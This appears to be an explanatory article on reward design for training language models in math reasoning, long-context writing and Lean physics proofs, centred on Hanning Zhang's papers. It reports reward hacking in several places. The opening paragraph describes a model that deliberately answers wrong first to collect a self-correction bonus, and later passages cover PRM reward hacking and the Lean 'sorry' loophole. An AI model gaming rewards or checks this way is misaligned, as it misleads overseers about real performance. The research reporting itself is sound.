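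The model exploited the reward even when it was based on known answers. To encourage self-correction, Xiong and colleagues tried a reward of 1.5 for a wrong first attempt followed by a right answer, and 1 for any other right final answer. After 150 steps of PPO, accuracy on MATH500 was 18.6% on first attempts and 77.6% on final answers. The checker graded every answer correctly, but the model had learned to give a wrong answer first and then correct it, because this earned a higher reward than solving the problem directly.

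### Online-DPO-R1 and the move to checked answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards from simple rules, mainly whether the final answer was correct. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) published Online-DPO-R1 as a blog post on 16 February. They used the same kind of reward, with no learned reward model, and asked whether simpler algorithms could replace PPO.

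Their main alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ to the same question, it minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the model's own change in log-probability as the score. In each round, the current model wrote several solutions to each problem, the rule scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring solutions formed a pair used to train the model for the next round. A problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong gives no useful pair, which is one reason DPO can learn less than PPO from the same problems. The other alternative, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), trains only on the successful solutions.

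The table shows some of the results that RLHFlow posted with the code. All the models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the average covers five sets of math problems, including AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
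| Supervised warm-up only | 20.0 | 73.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised warm-up, then DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

PPO did best among the methods that started directly from the base model, although the post's subtitle is "effective reasoning without the PPO overhead". About two-thirds of PPO's average lead over DPO comes from AIME, where PPO solved 13 problems and DPO solved 8, so the lead is less secure than it looks from the averages. DPO matched PPO only after a warm-up round of ordinary fine-tuning, which used extra training examples.

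The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. The model card, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, lists the untrained model's average as 30.2, which makes DPO's gain 16.8 points instead of 13.1. The results may also depend on the base model. Xiong and colleagues note that the same algorithms and data didn't bring similar improvements to Llama models, and suspect Qwen's mathematical pre-training is the reason.

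Zhang is third author of a NeurIPS 2025 paper on the same kind of training, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Its method varies the number of solutions sampled per problem according to how often the model succeeds and how strongly that problem's solutions would change its weights. Training converged in a half to a quarter as many updates. With an improved form of RAFT, the method raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score from 36.4% to 39.6%, but a 7-billion-weight model averaged about 49.1% with or without it.

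### Step-level rewards in 2026

Checking the final answer remains the usual way to reward mathematical reasoning in reinforcement learning. It takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it gives a long solution only one score and fully rewards bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers generally consider reward hacking inevitable when a process reward model is the only source of reward.

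Gadetsky and colleagues had more encouraging results with a PRM they trained without step labels or known answers. They used the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to each possible location of the first error, and judging several solutions together made these estimates more reliable. In reinforcement learning, a PRM trained on human labels quickly led to reward hacking, while the unsupervised PRM did so less often and less severely. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the unsupervised PRM gave 4% higher accuracy than rewards for correct final answers. Because that model is small and reward hacking still occurred, the result supports further study of step-level rewards but is not yet a reason to prefer them for training large models.

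PRMs are more reliable for choosing among finished solutions, because the model that wrote the solutions doesn't adapt to the PRM's flaws. With 256 solutions per problem from a small Llama model, the unsupervised PRM beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points.

Voting and answer-checking are of little use for proving theorems, because a proof has no short final answer to compare. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues instead train a reward model to evaluate whole proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Proofs can also be written in a formal language that a computer can check, an approach Zhang turned to in his work on physics.

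## Rewards for grounded long answers and for checked proofs

Summaries of news articles and proofs have no short final answer that a computer can compare with a known one. Hanning Zhang is first author of a paper on each kind of writing. *OpenGenAlign*, which concerns long answers drawn from documents, trains a reward model on another model's judgments. *PhysProver* takes its reward from Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows formally.

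### From RAG-Reward to OpenGenAlign

OpenGenAlign, the project from Zhang's NewsBreak internship, was first called RAG-Reward. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. In that version, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and trained on 35,000 pairs of responses. In the later version, they used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, collected 33,000 pairs, and described the subject more broadly as open-ended writing from long contexts. They kept the same three tasks. Although they called the contexts long, they limited prompts in the reinforcement learning runs to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. They published the paper in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a companion to the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing.

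The first task is to answer a question from web passages, for example why the price difference between grades of gasoline is almost always ten cents. The second is to turn a structured record of a business, with entries such as its address and whether it allows dogs, into a readable description. The third is to summarize a news article. Several language models respond to each prompt, and o3 compares the responses two at a time on four qualities:

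- **Freedom from hallucination:** the supplied material supports every detail in the response.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the response covers the essential points and leaves out irrelevant ones.
- **Reliability:** the response refers to the passages it relies on. The instructions to o3 call this attribution and include it only for question answering.
- **Efficiency:** the response is concise and clear.

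Hallucination has the highest priority, followed by comprehensiveness. In question answering, the other two criteria mainly decide between responses that are otherwise equal. Hallucination here means content that the documents don't support, whether or not it is true. A response that repeats a mistake in a passage therefore counts as faithful, while one that corrects the mistake from memory counts as hallucinating.

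For each pair, o3 writes out its reasoning and picks the better response, and the majority of three votes becomes the label. The reward model is trained on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The labels show only which response won, so the model has to learn from many examples how much each quality matters.

### How the reward model performed

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained agreed with o3 on 85.9% of the test pairs, compared with 72.9–78.1% for existing reward models. The earlier version has a similar gap, with 83.8% for the trained model and 78.1% for the best existing one. Skill at scoring one kind of output evidently doesn't carry over well to another, since some models that ranked highly for judging reasoning and safety did poorly in the earlier version. Skywork-Reward scored 69.3%, while UltraRM, which is better at judging helpfulness than reasoning, scored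 78.0%.

To see whether the reward model could improve other models, Zhang and colleagues first used RAFT, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model and GPT-4o each preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, with 50 meaning no improvement.

| Task | Mistral-7B, reward model | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o |
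|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 74.8 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Business descriptions | 66.4 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 57.8 |
| News summaries | 72.8 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

Responses improved on every task according to both judges, but the improvement on business descriptions was much smaller according to GPT-4o. This is odd because the reward model had its highest test accuracy, 88.2%, on that task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model has trouble with structured data. Another possible reason is reward hacking, which is more likely when the reward model picks the best of 16 responses than when it compares two ordinary ones. GPT-4o is also not an independent judge, since it labelled the reward model's training data.

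In the later version, Zhang and colleagues replaced RAFT with PPO, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 updates and the 3-billion-parameter one for 30. They again report better responses.

### What a fallible judge can teach

Human reviewers agreed with o3 on 81% of 300 sampled pairs. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 85%. Some of the disagreement probably doesn't reflect errors by o3, because two careful readers can differ on which summary is better.

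The disagreement matters more if it is systematic than if it is random. If o3 picked the worse response at random 19% of the time, the better one would win 81% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.81/0.19)\approx1.45$ points, so the reward model would still learn the right order, and more data would make that order more reliable. But if o3 consistently favors a certain style or misses a certain kind of error, more data only reinforces that bias in the reward model, and reinforcement learning then passes it on to other models.

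Some evidence suggests that errors in judging long text are systematic. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that reward models' performance varied with the length of a response and the position of the error in it. They also found that reward models that output a score generalized better than ones that write out a judgment, which favors the design used in OpenGenAlign.

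The 85.9% is how often the reward model agrees with o3, so it doesn't directly measure agreement with people. If people agree with o3 on 81% of the test pairs too, the reward model could agree with people on anywhere from 67% to 95% of them, and on about 72% if its disagreements with o3 are unrelated to people's. The reward model matches o3 more often than the human reviewers did, so part of its lead over existing reward models may come from learning o3 preferences that people don't share.

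### A reward from Lean

Lean removes this uncertainty about the label. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement to prove and a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement. One statement in the physics data is that the Minkowski matrix, which special relativity uses to combine distances in space and time, gives the identity matrix when multiplied by itself. For one dimension of time and three of space, the matrix has 1, −1, −1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the statement holds because each diagonal entry squares to 1. A model has to prove even this simple fact in steps that Lean accepts.

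Zhang and colleagues give a proof a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 otherwise. Any proof that contains "sorry", the equivalent "admit" or the search command "apply?" also scores 0. "Sorry" is a placeholder that lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished. Lean issues a warning but still processes the file, so a reward program that ignored the warning could give full marks to a one-word proof. Banning these few words was enough to close the known loopholes for reward hacking.

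Lean also automatically catches one kind of hallucination, the citation of results that do not exist. On a lemma from quantum field theory, the base model cited two nonexistent earlier results, and Lean rejected the proof. The trained model used results that were in the supplied file and completed the proof. Because a proof with a false citation gets no reward, this training does not need the special labels that R-Tuning used to discourage invention.

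### From 29,330 conjectures to 5,541 training examples

The data come from PhysLean, an open-source library of physics results in Lean. *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* (2025) argues for a community-run library of this kind. Zhang and colleagues extracted just over 3,000 lemmas with their proofs, in fields from classical mechanics to string theory, and set aside 250 for testing, leaving 2,933 for training. That is a very small training set by the standards of mathematics, where the developers of one earlier prover used eight million statements.

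To get more training examples, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write ten new conjectures from each training lemma, 29,330 in all. Lean accepted 6,971 of them as well formed, meaning every variable was defined and every result they referred to existed. Three open-source provers then tried to prove these, with 16 attempts per conjecture, and succeeded at least once on 2,608. Together with the original lemmas, this made 5,541 training examples.

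Most of the new conjectures are simple. From a lemma stating that $(M-N)v=Mv-Nv$ for matrices $M$ and $N$ and a vector $v$, Claude produced the conjecture that $M$ times the zero vector is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such variants mainly familiarize a model with PhysLean's names and conventions. The filter also removes any conjecture that existing provers, including the one they went on to train, can't prove, so the added data contain few problems that are truly new to that prover.

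### Group-relative training

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had trained to prove mathematical theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained it further with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ proofs of the same lemma, and each proof's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

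Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change. If 4 of 16 proofs pass, each gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. As in DPO, the model learns nothing from a lemma whose proofs all pass or all fail. PPO usually needs a second model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average.

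Every token in a proof gets the same advantage, so training penalizes a good opening step in a failed proof along with the mistake that followed. Zhang's earlier work on step scores tried to address this weakness of outcome rewards. To make early successes more likely, the researchers ordered the lemmas from shortest known proof to longest. Training took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

### Six more lemmas

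The table shows the percentage of test lemmas for which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The number of lemmas in each field can be worked out from the percentages.

| Field | Lemmas | Base model | PhysProver | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and foundational | 51 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 52.9 |
| Particle and string | 67 | 23.9 | 26.9 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| Relativity | 61 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 21.3 | 29.5 |
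| Quantum field theory | 71 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| All | 250 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 34.4 |

PhysProver proved 91 lemmas and the base model proved 85. The gain of six is spread over all four fields, but it is small enough that chance could explain much of it. In a separate run, the score varied between 34.8% and 36.0% across saved versions of the model, a range of three lemmas. Zhang and colleagues attributed the peak to random noise.

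PhysProver also beat GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet overall, though it led Claude by only five lemmas and trailed both in quantum field theory. The supplied material is about a third longer in that field than in the others, and the researchers suggest that larger models make better use of it. Newer models have since superseded both, so the comparison doesn't show how a small specialized prover would do against current systems.

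On MiniF2F, a set of 244 mathematical statements in Lean, the model's score rose from 68.4% to 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on physics also helps with mathematics, but the difference is only three problems. The model solved four more medium-difficulty problems and one fewer from the AIME competition.

The training method had a clearer effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with proofs written by people or by other provers, lowered the physics score from 34.0% to 27.6%, a loss of 16 lemmas. RAFT, which uses only the model's own correct proofs, raised the original score to 35.6%, two lemmas short of GRPO. The researchers argue that an already specialized model has more difficulty learning from proofs in an unfamiliar style. As support, they show that the fine-tuned model was less certain of its own output than the RAFT and GRPO models. They give no such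 figure for the base model, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning reduced certainty or the other methods increased it.

### Valid proofs and apt physics

Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that its reward lets the model learn the foundations of physics rigorously. Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the physical world or whether the statement is worth proving. For example, a generated conjecture that assumed a particle's mass was both positive and negative could have a valid proof and pass both filters, because anything follows from a contradiction. People have to judge whether the physics is sound, and the paper credits a co-author, Bingxu Meng, with doing this for the models' outputs.

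OpenGenAlign has a similar limit, since a response can be faithful to a document that is wrong. The two rewards differ more under heavy training. Reward hacking of a learned scorer becomes more likely, but a valid proof remains valid however the model came to write it. However, Lean cannot assess whether a lemma matters, whereas o3 can assess whether a summary includes what matters.

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a test closer to how physicists work, with 200 Lean statements based on university textbooks and physics competitions. Ruida Wang, Rui Pan and Tong Zhang worked on both Lean4Physics and PhysProver. Most specialized mathematical provers did no better on the test than general models, and Li and colleagues suggest the provers may have overfitted to mathematics. Supplying PhysLib, the team's library of units and basic theorems, raised scores by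 11.9% on average. Hanning Zhang and his co-authors did not test PhysProver on these problems, so it is unknown whether practice with PhysLean's lemmas helps with textbook problems.

### Authorship and release

In December 2025 Hanning Zhang listed the physics paper on his homepage as "ScaleML-Prover", probably after Tong Zhang's research group, and said it was under review for ACL 2026. He and his colleagues posted it as a preprint under its present title on 22 January 2026, and no conference or journal publication has been found since. He shares first authorship with Ruida Wang, Rui Pan and Wenyuan Wang. Ruida Wang had the initial idea, and Hanning Zhang built the systems for generating conjectures and for training, ran all the experiments and wrote most of the text.

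The authors promised to release the data and the model, and the paper links to a GitHub repository under Zhang's name, but it is unclear whether the repository contains either. Joseph Tooby-Smith, the physicist behind PhysLean, summarized the paper on the project's chat forum four days after it appeared and could say only that the repository might be where they would be found. He most wanted a comparison with Aristotle, another theorem prover, but the paper doesn't include one. Another participant pointed to Ax-Prover, an earlier system whose developers had tested it on quantum mechanics. The authors describe their work as the first to improve formal theorem proving in physics, but given Ax-Prover, the claim is safer if limited to training a prover on physics.
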